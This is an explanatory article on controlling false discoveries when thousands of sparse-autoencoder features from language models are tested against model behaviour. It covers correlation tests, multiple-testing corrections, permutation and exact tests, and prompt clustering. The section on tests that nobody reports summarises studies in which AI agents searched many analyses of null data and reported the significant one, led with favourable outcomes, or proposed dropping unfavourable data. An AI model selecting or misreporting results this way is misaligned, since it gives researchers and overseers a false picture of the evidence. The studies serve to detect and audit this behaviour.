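# Controlling false discoveries when thousands of learned features are tested against a model's behaviour

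## How a feature screen works

A feature screen tests thousands of features from inside a language model, one at a time, for association with something the model does, and reports those that pass a threshold. The behaviour, or outcome, might be failure on a task, refusal of a request, or the score a grader gives an answer. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain language models from their internal workings, run screens to learn which of the many things a model represents are associated with that behaviour. Screens apply old and fairly simple statistics to newer and odder features, most of which come from a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

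### Sparse autoencoders and their features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still used in experiments, the list has 768 numbers. Single entries rarely mean anything. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) work from two hypotheses about why. The first is that the model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations rather than as a single entry. The second is that it fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

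An SAE is a small network that tries to undo this packing. It has an encoder, which turns the activation vector $x$ of one token into a much longer list $f(x)$, and a decoder, which rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction. The function $\sigma$ sets negative or small values to zero, so a feature is either silent or positive. Training adjusts the weights to make two quantities small together. In the version that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, the loss is

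$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0 ,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the features that are not zero. The constant $\lambda$ is the price of each additional active feature. Other designs keep the $K$ largest activations for each token and discard the rest.

The researcher chooses the number of features before training, and makes it large because concepts are hypothesised to far outnumber dimensions. A widely used SAE for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features for the model's 768 dimensions, a factor of 32. The smallest SAEs in Gemma Scope have $2^{14}$ = 16,384 features and the largest about a million. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million, though 65% of them never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

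Most features are inactive on most text because the training loss penalises having many active at once. The penalty is based on the assumption that all the text on the internet may touch on a vast number of concepts, while any one sentence touches on few. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained their SAEs towards targets of between 10 and 150 active features per token. If 100 out of 16,384 features are active, that is about 0.6% of them. A minority of features fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines these.

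### From prompts to a matrix

A screen starts with $n$ prompts. The researcher runs the model on each one and records the outcome as a score or a yes/no label. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model got 239 right and 61 wrong, so the outcome is a column of 300 labels.

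The SAE produces a value for every token, but the outcome has one value for every prompt, so each feature's activations must be pooled into a single value per prompt. Suppose a prompt has six tokens and a feature's activations on them are 0, 0, 0, 3.0, 0 and 0.6. The mean is 0.6 and the maximum is 3.0. A third option is to record only whether the feature fired at all, which gives 1 here. Moghadasi and Ghaderi took the mean over the last three tokens, so that the position just before the answer would count heavily. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, took the maximum of each of 65,536 features over a whole document and, for some analyses, reduced it to whether the feature fired.

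If the six-token prompt grew to sixty tokens with no further firing, the feature's mean activation would drop to 0.06 and its maximum would stay at 3.0. Mean pooling therefore dilutes a feature that fires on one decisive word. The maximum avoids this but depends on a single token, which makes it more sensitive to outliers, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out. That paper compared pooling methods on three text-classification tasks; the maximum did best on two of them and the last token's activation on the third. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) found the maximum consistently better than the mean when the model's answer runs over many tokens, but preferred the mean for setting the strength of interventions on long reasoning tasks. Because no method is best everywhere, a researcher may be tempted to try several and keep the one with the best-looking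 results, but each extra attempt adds another round of tests.

After pooling, the data consist of a matrix with $n$ rows, one per prompt, and $m$ columns, one per feature, along with a vector of $n$ outcomes. The screen runs one test per feature, comparing its column against the outcomes.

A screen with $n = 500$ prompts and $m = 16{,}384$ features, the width of the smaller Gemma Scope SAEs, produces a matrix with about 8.2 million entries. Most are zero even after pooling. A prompt of 50 tokens with 100 active features per token can activate at most 5,000 features, and usually activates fewer because neighbouring tokens tend to share some. The matrix has almost 33 columns for every row, and it is common to have more features than samples. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses 500 recorded attempts and 2,048 features to look for signs of success and failure in a robot controller, and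 Moghadasi and Ghaderi had 82 features for every prompt.

### One test per feature

The null hypothesis for a single feature is that the feature has no association with the outcome in the population of prompts the researcher sampled from. A feature for which this is true is called a null feature. Even a null feature will show some association in a finite sample, so the test must compare the observed association with what chance alone could produce.

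Eight prompts are enough to see how. The model fails on the first four and succeeds on the others, and one feature has these pooled activations:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed (1 = yes) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature activation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature averages 1.5 on the failures and 0.5 on the successes, a difference in means of 1.0. If failure is unrelated to the feature (the null hypothesis), every set of four prompts out of the eight was equally likely to be the failures. There are 70 such sets, and 50 of them give a difference of at least 1.0 in either direction, so a difference this large is not unusual. The proportion, 50/70 or 0.71, is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis holds.

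By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below 0.05. The p-value is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the hypothesis is true. Many readers nevertheless take a p-value of 0.03 to mean a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true, a mistake that *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists as serious and widespread. In a feature screen, a reader who makes this mistake will believe that 97% of hits with that p-value are real.

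The difference in means has a drawback when there are thousands of features to compare, because it depends on each feature's scale. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's screen, the two features at the top of the list had gaps of 10.1 and 0.75 between failures and successes, yet they separated the two groups about equally well once the authors divided each gap by the feature's own spread. Pearson's correlation coefficient has the division built in:

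$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}} .$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature's pooled activation on prompt $i$, $y_i$ is the outcome, and the bars mark averages. The coefficient runs from −1 to +1. A positive value means the activation tends to be higher where the outcome is higher, and 0 means no linear relation. In the eight-prompt example the numerator is 2 and the denominator is $\sqrt{16 \times 2} = 5.66$, so $r = 0.35$.

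Pearson's $r$ works for scores and for yes/no labels alike. With labels it is the difference in means under another scale:

$$r = (\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0)\,\frac{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{s_x},$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_0$ are the feature's averages on failures and successes, $q$ is the share of prompts that failed and $s_x$ is the standard deviation of the feature over all prompts (computed with $n$, not $n-1$, in the denominator). The example gives $1.0 \times 0.5 / 1.41 = 0.35$ again. This is why it makes little difference at this stage which of the common scores a researcher picks. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe a practice in which some people rank features by correlation, some by differences between class means and some by a separate test for each feature. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference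 in means by a standard error that allows the two groups to have different spreads. Rank correlations, which use only the order of the values, are a further option.

To turn $r$ into a p-value without listing every arrangement of labels, the standard test computes

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and looks it up in Student's t-distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. For the eight prompts $t$ is 0.93 and the p-value 0.39, a good way from the 0.71 that came from counting. The formula is exact for normally distributed data, and eight values of which five are zero are nothing like normal. The documentation of SciPy, the Python library that many researchers use for this test, includes normality in its statement of the null hypothesis. It also warns that $r$ does not exist for a constant column, which in a screen means any feature that stays silent on all the prompts. Such features drop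 out before testing. In the 500-prompt example, suppose for simplicity that all 16,384 features fire somewhere, so that there are 16,384 tests.

For larger samples there is a handier approximation, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher:

$$z \approx \operatorname{atanh}(r)\,\sqrt{n-3}, \qquad \operatorname{atanh}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

If the feature is null, $z$ behaves roughly like a draw from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For small correlations $\operatorname{atanh}(r)$ is nearly equal to $r$, and $\sqrt{497}$ is 22.3, so with 500 prompts $z$ is a little over 22 times the correlation:

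| $r$ | $z$ at $n = 500$ | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 2.24 | 0.025 |
| 0.15 | 3.37 | 0.00075 |
| 0.20 | 4.52 | 0.000006 |

A two-sided test counts strong negative correlations as extreme, as well as strong positive ones. This suits a screen because a feature that is less active when the model fails may be as interesting as one that is more active. The 0.05 threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.088 in either direction. This is a weak association, since a feature at the threshold accounts for less than 1% of the variance in the outcome.

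### Why researchers search widely

A researcher could avoid most of the problems described below by choosing one feature in advance and testing only that. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the best-developed argument against this. They start from disappointing results for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues built 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers on SAE features did no better than classifiers on the model's raw activations. Wu and colleagues found that simple prompting beat SAEs both at detecting a concept in a text and at steering a model towards one. Peng and colleagues observe that in all these tasks somebody names the concept beforehand. When the concept is already known, the SAE is an unnecessary step, and its reconstruction contains less information than the activations it came from.

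They claim that SAEs are useful for finding unknown concepts rather than testing known ones. In one of their examples, researchers wanted to find the properties of news headlines that predict how many readers click, but had no list of candidates. An SAE supplied thousands of fairly specific concepts, which the researchers could filter by association with clicks and then put into words. The project produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. A screen for the causes of a model's failures can likewise use an SAE to supply candidates when researchers have none. If they already suspect that long prompts cause the failures, they can compare long prompts with short ones without an SAE.

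Peng and colleagues add that a discovery of this kind can be checked. Once a screen finds a feature that seems to stand for, say, questions about dates, a researcher can label prompts for that concept directly and test whether the association with failure remains, without using the SAE again. This check would expose a feature that tracks its concept badly. They also concede that the line between known and unknown concepts may be less sharp than they draw it, and that a reader who thinks the important problems all involve known concepts has no reason to be persuaded. For screens, the argument seems sound as a reason to look at many features, but it doesn't establish how much to believe about the highest-ranked ones.

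A feature screen takes little computing time. Moghadasi and Ghaderi collected their activations in about ten minutes on a laptop and ran all 24,576 tests in less than thirty seconds.

If all 16,384 features were null, about 819 would still pass the 0.05 threshold by chance, so the screen needs to correct for the number of tests. Features also overlap, as one for "dog" and one for "pet" would, so their results are correlated. The problem is to determine what the available corrections still guarantee under that correlation.

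## Why thousands of tests produce false findings

Testing 16,384 null features produces an average of 819 false hits, because each feature has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Overlap between features does not change this average, but it affects how much the number of hits varies between screens. If the tests were independent, 95% of screens on pure noise would produce between about 765 and 874 hits. If all the features were copies of one feature, 95% of screens would produce no hits and the other 5% would produce 16,384, which still averages 819.

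For $m$ independent tests of null features at a threshold of 0.05, the probability of at least one false hit is $1 - 0.95^m$. This probability exceeds one half at 14 tests and 99% at 90. At 16,384 tests it is within about $10^{-365}$ of 1. With a stricter threshold of 0.001, the screen would still produce about 16 false hits on average. At 0.0001 it would average 1.6, with an 81% chance of at least one.

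### The largest correlation that noise produces

A researcher with hundreds of hits will probably start with the largest correlations. Suppose again that every feature is null and the tests are independent. The largest correlation, ignoring sign, stays below some value $c$ only if all 16,384 correlations do. This has probability $(1 - p_c)^{16384}$, where $p_c$ is the two-sided p-value for a correlation of $c$. Setting this probability to one half gives $p_c = 0.000042$, which corresponds to a $z$ of 4.09 and, with 500 prompts, to a correlation of 0.18. So in half of all screens on pure noise, the best feature has a correlation stronger than 0.18, and in nine out of ten, its correlation lies between 0.17 and 0.21. A p-value of 0.00004 would be strong evidence in a single planned test, but it is typical for the best of 16,384 null features.

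Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, give a general formula. If $R$ is the largest absolute correlation between a pure-noise outcome and $m$ unrelated variables over $n$ samples, then for large $m$ and $n$

$$P\left(nR^2 \le 2\ln m - \ln\ln m + t\right) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{e^{-t/2}}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right).$$

The median again comes out at 0.18 for the running example. The leading term makes $R$ roughly $\sqrt{2\ln m / n}$, so the number of features matters only through its logarithm, while the number of prompts matters a good deal more. The typical largest correlations for normally distributed data are:

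| Prompts | 16,384 features | About a million features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 2,000 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

SAE features are neither independent nor normally distributed. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 variables and found that the distribution of the largest correlation changed little between when all the variables were unrelated and when half were correlated with each other at 0.8. But the formula requires data without heavy tails, so 0.18 is only a rough guide for features that fire rarely and strongly.

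Combining features raises the chance correlation further. By the same approximation, the best combination of ten null features has a correlation of roughly 0.5 with the outcome on the 500 prompts used to select them. In a genetics example from Fan and colleagues, a standard selection method chose 25 of more than 47,000 measurements to predict the activity of one gene in 90 people. The fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones. They argue that this correlation means little until it is compared with the best fit that 25 measurements could achieve on noise.

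### When some of the associations are real

Real screens presumably contain some real associations, so it matters what share of the hits are real. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives an example very close to a feature screen. An economist runs an experiment on how people react to a piece of information, collects their written answers, and uses an SAE to record which of about 10,000 concepts appear in each answer. Suppose the information affects 100 of these concepts. If the economist tests each concept at the 5% level and finds all 100, the other 9,900 will add 495 false hits, so about 83% of the 595 hits will be false.

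Finding all 100 is the ideal case, as Carlson notes. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real association, and it depends on the strength of the association, the number of samples and the threshold. In the 500-prompt example, a feature whose true correlation with the outcome is 0.10 has an expected $z$ of 2.24. The observed $z$ varies around this with a standard deviation of 1, so it exceeds the threshold of 1.96 about 61% of the time. The power is 20% for a true correlation of 0.05 and above 99% for 0.20.

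If a screen has $m_0$ null features, $m_1$ real ones and a threshold $\alpha$, the share of false hits is about

$$\frac{m_0\,\alpha}{m_0\,\alpha + m_1 \times \text{power}} .$$

With 16,384 features and a threshold of 0.05, this gives:

| Real features | True correlation 0.05 | True correlation 0.10 | True correlation 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% false | 99% false | 99% false |
| 100 | 98% false | 93% false | 89% false |
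| 1,000 | 79% false | 56% false | 44% false |

A hundred mutually uncorrelated features could not each have a correlation of 0.20 with the same outcome, because together they would explain four times its variance. Parts of the table therefore hold only if the real features overlap heavily, as SAE features may.

The number of real features matters more than their strength, and the researcher doesn't know that number. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) expresses the same relation in terms of odds. The odds that a positive result is real equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of power to the false-positive rate. At a threshold of 0.05, that ratio cannot exceed 20. In Carlson's example, the odds before the test are 1 to 99, so even perfect power raises them to only about 1 to 5.

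A stricter significance threshold lowers the share of hits that are false, but it also reduces power, especially for weak associations. Suppose 100 features have true correlations of 0.10. Moving the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0001 cuts the false share from 93% to about 25%, but the number of real features found drops from 61 to 5. If the true correlations are 0.20, the stricter threshold finds 73 of the 100, and 2% of the hits are false.

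### A dead salmon and an untrained network

Brain imaging researchers met this problem earlier. They divide a scan of the brain into small cubes called voxels and test each one for a change in signal while the subject does a task. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. At a threshold of 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels showed a significant signal change, several of them clustered inside the brain cavity. When the researchers controlled either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, no voxels remained significant, even when they raised the permitted rate to 25%.

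Chance alone would produce about eight such voxels on average. Finding sixteen is not surprising, because neighbouring voxels carry similar signals and false positives therefore tend to cluster. The experiment used a joke to criticise uncorrected testing. In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that between 60% and 75% of 2008 brain-imaging papers in five journals had corrected for multiple tests. Many of the others combined a strict threshold with a minimum cluster size. They used the same cut-offs regardless of the number of voxels, although a threshold of 0.001 lets through about 15 false positives among 15,000 voxels and 45 among 45,000. Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers avoided correction because they did not want to lose results to reduced statistical power.

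*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, an early Google language model, using random weights so that the model had learned nothing. The test used 300 sentences from film reviews, with the model's activations averaged over each sentence. Each layer's principal components are the directions along which these activations vary most, and each component was then correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Some components passed the 0.05 significance threshold, for which a correlation of 0.11 is enough with 300 sentences.

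The paper omits any correction on purpose, to show what an uncorrected analysis returns. It describes this case as "the easy one", because these weak correlations are not expected to survive standard corrections such as Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg. The figure is therefore a good argument for correcting, but it is not evidence against a screen that does correct. The photographs could not have affected a dead salmon, but a random network still receives the words of the review and passes them on in scrambled form, so some of its components may have a real, if uninteresting, association with sentiment. The paper's harder cases are of this kind, and it handles them by comparing a trained network with randomised ones.

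### Tests that nobody reports

The counts above cover a single screen, but a researcher may have tried several layers, SAEs, pooling rules, sets of prompts or definitions of failure before choosing it. Four layers, two SAEs for each, three pooling rules and three definitions of failure make 72 screens, or about 1.2 million tests if each SAE has 16,384 features. Suppose the researcher corrects each screen so that it has only a 5% chance of producing any hit on pure noise. If all 72 screens were pure noise and independent, the chance of at least one producing a hit would be $1 - 0.95^{72}$, or 97.5%. A paper that described only a screen with a hit would appear to have handled multiple testing correctly.

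The 72 screens are not independent, since three pooling rules applied to the same activations will often agree. Kamitani and Shirakawa use the same formula with an effective number of independent analyses in the exponent. For the 72 screens, this number might be far lower than 72, but even if it were only 14, the chance of a false finding would be 51%. Carlson argues that trying many SAEs in search of a desired result is unlikely to succeed, because different SAEs tend to learn similar features. This is a fair reason to count ten SAEs as fewer than ten attempts, but it doesn't apply to trying ten sets of prompts, since each new set brings its own noise.

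Selective reporting long predates language models. Bennett and colleagues complained that some researchers corrected certain comparisons and not others, depending on how each came out. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that the labour of running an analysis used to limit how many anyone could try. AI agents that write and run their own analyses have largely removed that limit. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent fit 100 statistical models to a dataset and report one. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A reader of the final report would have had little chance of noticing the other 99 models. An AI reviewer that saw only a summary of the reported model found no major error in 86% of cases, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a smaller sample.

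*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome, and agents were asked for one compelling, defensible finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result on 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%. The tests themselves were sound, since GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses came out significant only 4% to 6% of the time on fresh data with no effects. If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each once would produce at least one significant result about 60% of the time. The two GPT models must therefore have exceeded that rate by varying other things, such as which participants to include.

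An agent can select results this way without intending to. On a different dataset, about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes, described this in its log as a check on breadth, and then led with the outcome that had the clearest negative estimate. In another task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to name the most statistically compelling finding because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence".

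Findings about particular models may not last. Miao and colleagues reported that agents told to hold pro- or anti-immigration views reached conclusions that matched those views, and Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this on an older Claude model but not on two newer ones. The newer models did still search for significant results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), a report on agents that help with product experiments, describes the same problem outside the laboratory, in sessions where the agent suggested removing the readings from unfavourable days. The team now audits completed sessions for this behaviour.

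None of these studies involved SAE features, but the same behaviour seems easy to carry out in a feature screen. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's tests each ran in under thirty seconds, so an agent that already had the activations could run all 72 variants in about half an hour.

### Which tests belong to the family

To apply a correction, a researcher has to decide which set of tests to count. Statisticians call this set the family. In the running example, the family could be the 16,384 tests of the reported screen, the 1.2 million tests of all 72 variants, or a set smaller than either.

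One argument for a narrow family is that someone who wants to know which features correlate with refusals has no obvious reason to demand stronger evidence because the same researcher also ran a screen on arithmetic errors. A wide family also has no natural boundary, since the argument for including a researcher's other screens would seem to apply to the whole laboratory's. Widening the family also reduces statistical power. Suppose the researcher sets the threshold so that pure noise exceeds it anywhere in the family only 5% of the time. For one screen, the threshold is a correlation of about 0.21, and a feature with a true correlation of 0.25 exceeds it 85% of the time. For 72 independent screens, the threshold rises to about 0.24 and the power drops to 59%.

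A researcher could narrow the search further by choosing, say, 50 features in advance from their descriptions. The largest chance correlation would then typically be 0.11 instead of 0.18. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows a short list of candidates as long as the researcher reports it and treats it as an assumption. Carlson objects to narrowing because it confines the search to what the researcher already thought important, which defeats the purpose of using an SAE, and because it gives the researcher one more choice to adjust.

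The family of tests should be wide because a false finding can come from any test whose result the researcher would have reported if it had come out well. If a hit at either layer 6 or layer 20 would have supported the claim that the model represents its own failures, the screen at each layer was a chance to make that claim. The choice of family must also not depend on the results. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents often corrected their own p-values for multiple tests, but the correction did not fix them because the agents had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

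It seems right to correct across all tests together when they are different routes to the same claim, such as different layers, SAEs or pooling rules, and to correct separately for distinct questions that the researcher wrote down beforehand. Correcting across more tests causes a moderate loss of power, because the evidence required grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. Correction is harder when a researcher kept no record of what they tried, because the number of tests is unknown. The results can still suggest hypotheses to test on new prompts.

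## When the individual p-values are wrong to begin with

A correction for multiple tests works only if the individual p-values are valid, meaning that a null feature has a p-value below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, below 0.001 at most 0.1% of the time, and so on down to the screen's threshold. For 16,384 features, the simplest correction (Bonferroni's) divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 3 in a million. A formula that is accurate near 0.05 can be wrong by a factor of thousands at that level, because approximations to a distribution are usually worst in its far tails. Feature screens are prone to such errors because most features are inactive on most prompts and the prompts often come in related groups.

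### Correlations that come from a single prompt

Suppose a feature fires on one prompt, number $k$, with activation $a$, and is silent on the other $n-1$. Its mean is $a/n$ and its sum of squared deviations is $a^2(n-1)/n$. The numerator of Pearson's $r$ reduces to $a(y_k - \bar{y})$, because every other prompt contributes zero. If $s_y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome (computed with $n$), then

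$$r = \frac{a\,(y_k - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{a^2\,\frac{n-1}{n}}\;\sqrt{n\,s_y^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}} \cdot \frac{y_k - \bar{y}}{s_y}.$$

The activation cancels, and the correlation depends only on that prompt's standardised outcome, which is its distance from the mean in standard deviations.

Some outcomes have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. Answer length is an example, since one runaway answer can be many times longer than the rest. Suppose a feature fires on only one of 500 prompts, and that prompt has the longest answer, with a standardised length of 8. Then $r$ is 8/22.3, or 0.36, and the textbook formula gives a $t$ of 8.6 and a p-value near $10^{-16}$. But if the feature has nothing to do with length, the longest answer was equally likely to fall on any of the 500 prompts, so the p-value should be 1/500, or 0.002.

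The textbook formula assumes normal data, in which an outcome 8 standard deviations from the mean practically never occurs. Here one has occurred, and chance determines only which prompt it fell on. A feature that fires on hundreds of prompts is less affected, because the extreme outcome is then one of many in the calculation. If 1,000 null features each fire on a single prompt, on average two will fire on the extreme one by chance, and those features will pass any correction.

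Yes/no outcomes have the same problem when failures are rare. With 8 failures in 500 prompts, each failure is 7.8 standard deviations above the mean outcome. A feature that fires only on one failing prompt gets a textbook p-value below $10^{-15}$, even though a null feature that fires once has a 1.6% chance of firing on a failure.

Carlson's large-sample guarantees for SAE screens require each feature's variance to stay above a fixed minimum and its tails to be fairly light, which Carlson considers highly plausible for features recorded as present or absent. But a feature present in one text out of 500 has a variance of only 0.002, so relying on these guarantees for the rarest features seems risky.

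### The permutation test

The argument about the 500 prompts is a small permutation test. The general version for one feature needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution:

1. Compute the absolute correlation $|r|$ between the feature and the real outcomes.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the prompts, leave the feature's column in place, and compute the absolute correlation again.
3. Repeat the second step $B$ times and count the shuffles, $b$, whose absolute correlation is at least as large as the real one.
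4. Report $p = (b+1)/(B+1)$.

Adding one to both numbers is essential. If the feature is null, the real arrangement of outcomes is one more random arrangement, so its correlation is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$. It has a $1/(B+1)$ chance of exceeding all the shuffles, and when it does, the p-value should be $1/(B+1)$. The more obvious formula, $b/B$, gives zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, consider a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles. Even if no gene is related to the outcome, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero and survive every correction at every threshold. In the running example, about 16 features would.

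The add-one rule also sets a minimum number of shuffles. For a p-value to reach 3 in a million, $B+1$ must be at least 16,384/0.05, or 327,680. With that many, a feature passes only if no shuffle matches it, so the result depends partly on luck. A feature whose p-value would be one in a million if every possible arrangement were counted still has a 28% chance of failing. About 33 million shuffles would reduce the error in a p-value near the threshold to around 10%. Even the minimum takes about 2.7 trillion multiplications for the whole matrix, which is feasible on a laptop. Methods that use each shuffle for all features at once need far fewer shuffles.

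A researcher who prefers the textbook formula can check it by shuffling the outcomes once, running the whole screen and counting the hits, all of which must be false. If a few such runs produce several hits when the correction should allow almost none, the p-values are wrong. Carlson recommends placebo labels of this kind for a related purpose, finding out when a procedure stops controlling its error rate.

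### Exact tests and the smallest possible p-value

When the outcome is yes/no and the feature is recorded as firing or silent, shuffling is unnecessary because a formula can count all the arrangements. This is Fisher's exact test. It also shows how small a p-value a rare feature can reach. Suppose $n_1$ of $n$ prompts are failures and the feature fires on $k$ prompts. The most extreme result in favour of failure is that all $k$ are failures, and its probability under the null hypothesis is

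$$p_{\min} = \frac{\binom{n_1}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \frac{n_1}{n} \cdot \frac{n_1 - 1}{n-1} \cdots \frac{n_1 - k + 1}{n - k + 1}.$$

In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's screen, with its 61 failures in 300 prompts, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/24,576, or 2.03 in a million. A feature that fires only on failures must fire on at least eight prompts to pass, since its p-value is 10.8 in a million with seven and 1.99 in a million with eight. One that fires only on successes needs more than 50, because successes are more common. The size of the activations doesn't affect the minimum, since no arrangement of labels gives a larger difference in means than one where every firing prompt is a failure.

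Other tests give very different p-values for the same data. The table below assumes a feature that fires on some of the failures, with the same strength each time, and never on successes. The last column uses Welch's test with 60 degrees of freedom, the cautious choice that Moghadasi and Ghaderi made.

| Failures on which the feature fires | Textbook test of $r$ | Exact test | Welch's test |
|---|---|---|---|
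| 6 | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.013 |
| 8 | $6 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.004 |
| 20 | $5 \times 10^{-23}$ | $8 \times 10^{-16}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |

A feature becomes significant after six failures under the textbook test, after eight under the exact test, and only after 20 under Welch's test. Approximate p-values can therefore be too large as well as too small. Welch's test would have missed rare features that the exact test could detect.

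A continuous outcome allows more distinct arrangements, but still a limited number. With 500 prompts, a feature that fires on two of them at different strengths can be matched to the outcomes in 500 × 499 ways, so its p-value cannot fall below 4 in a million. It therefore cannot meet a threshold of 3 in a million, however strong the real association is.

### Dropping features before the test

The statistician Tarone showed how to correct only for the features that could pass. *CALDERA*, a paper on bacterial genetics, explains that Bonferroni's guarantee comes from adding up each null feature's chance of passing. A feature whose smallest possible p-value is above the threshold has no chance of passing, so it adds nothing to the sum. *Identifying statistically significant combinatorial markers for survival analysis* (Relator, Terada and Sese, 2018) calls such hypotheses untestable.

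Removing the untestable features raises the threshold, which may make some of them testable again, so Tarone's method finds the smallest $K$ such that at most $K$ features could reach a p-value of $0.05/K$, and uses $0.05/K$ as the threshold. Suppose only 4,000 of the 24,576 features in the GPT-2 screen fired on seven or more prompts. Dividing 0.05 by 4,000 gives a threshold of 12.5 in a million. A feature that fires on seven prompts can reach this if all seven are failures, but a feature that fires on only six can't, so exactly 4,000 features are testable and $K$ is 4,000. A feature that fires on seven failures and no successes now passes.

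Tarone's method is safe because it uses the number of failures and the number of prompts on which each feature fires, but not which prompts failed. For a null feature, every arrangement of the outcomes is equally likely whatever its activations are. A rule based only on the activations and the number of failures therefore cannot favour features whose activations happen to line up with the outcomes, so the p-values of the features it keeps are as valid as before. The same is true of simpler rules, such as keeping only features that fire on at least ten prompts. Carlson calls dropping features that never fire in the sample "benign".

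A filter that uses the outcome does not have this protection. Suppose a researcher ranks 16,384 null features by their correlation with failure, keeps the top 500 and divides 0.05 by 500 to get a threshold of 0.0001. Every feature with a p-value below that is already among the 500, so the screen has the same 81% chance of a false hit as testing all 16,384 features at 0.0001. Keeping only features that fire on at least eight failures has a milder form of the same fault, which the researcher can avoid by counting prompts of either kind. A researcher who tries several cut-offs and reports the one with the most hits also uses the outcome. Carlson accepts outcome-based filtering only with sample splitting, where the researcher chooses features on one part of the data and tests them on the other.

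Outcome-blind filtering adds only a little power for the features that remain. With 500 prompts, going from 16,384 tests to 4,000 lowers the correlation needed for significance from about 0.21 to 0.19. Its larger benefit may be removing the features whose textbook p-values are least reliable. Filtering will also miss a real but very rare cause of failure, though the screen could not have confirmed it with so few prompts anyway.

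### Prompts that are not independent

The permutation test treats every arrangement of outcomes as equally likely, which is wrong if some prompts resemble each other. Prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together and to activate the same features, and repeated answers to one prompt are even more alike. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that benchmark prompts typically come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases.

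Clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate by a factor called the design effect. For an average over clusters of $g$ observations each, the design effect is $1 + (g-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two observations in the same cluster. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same variance.

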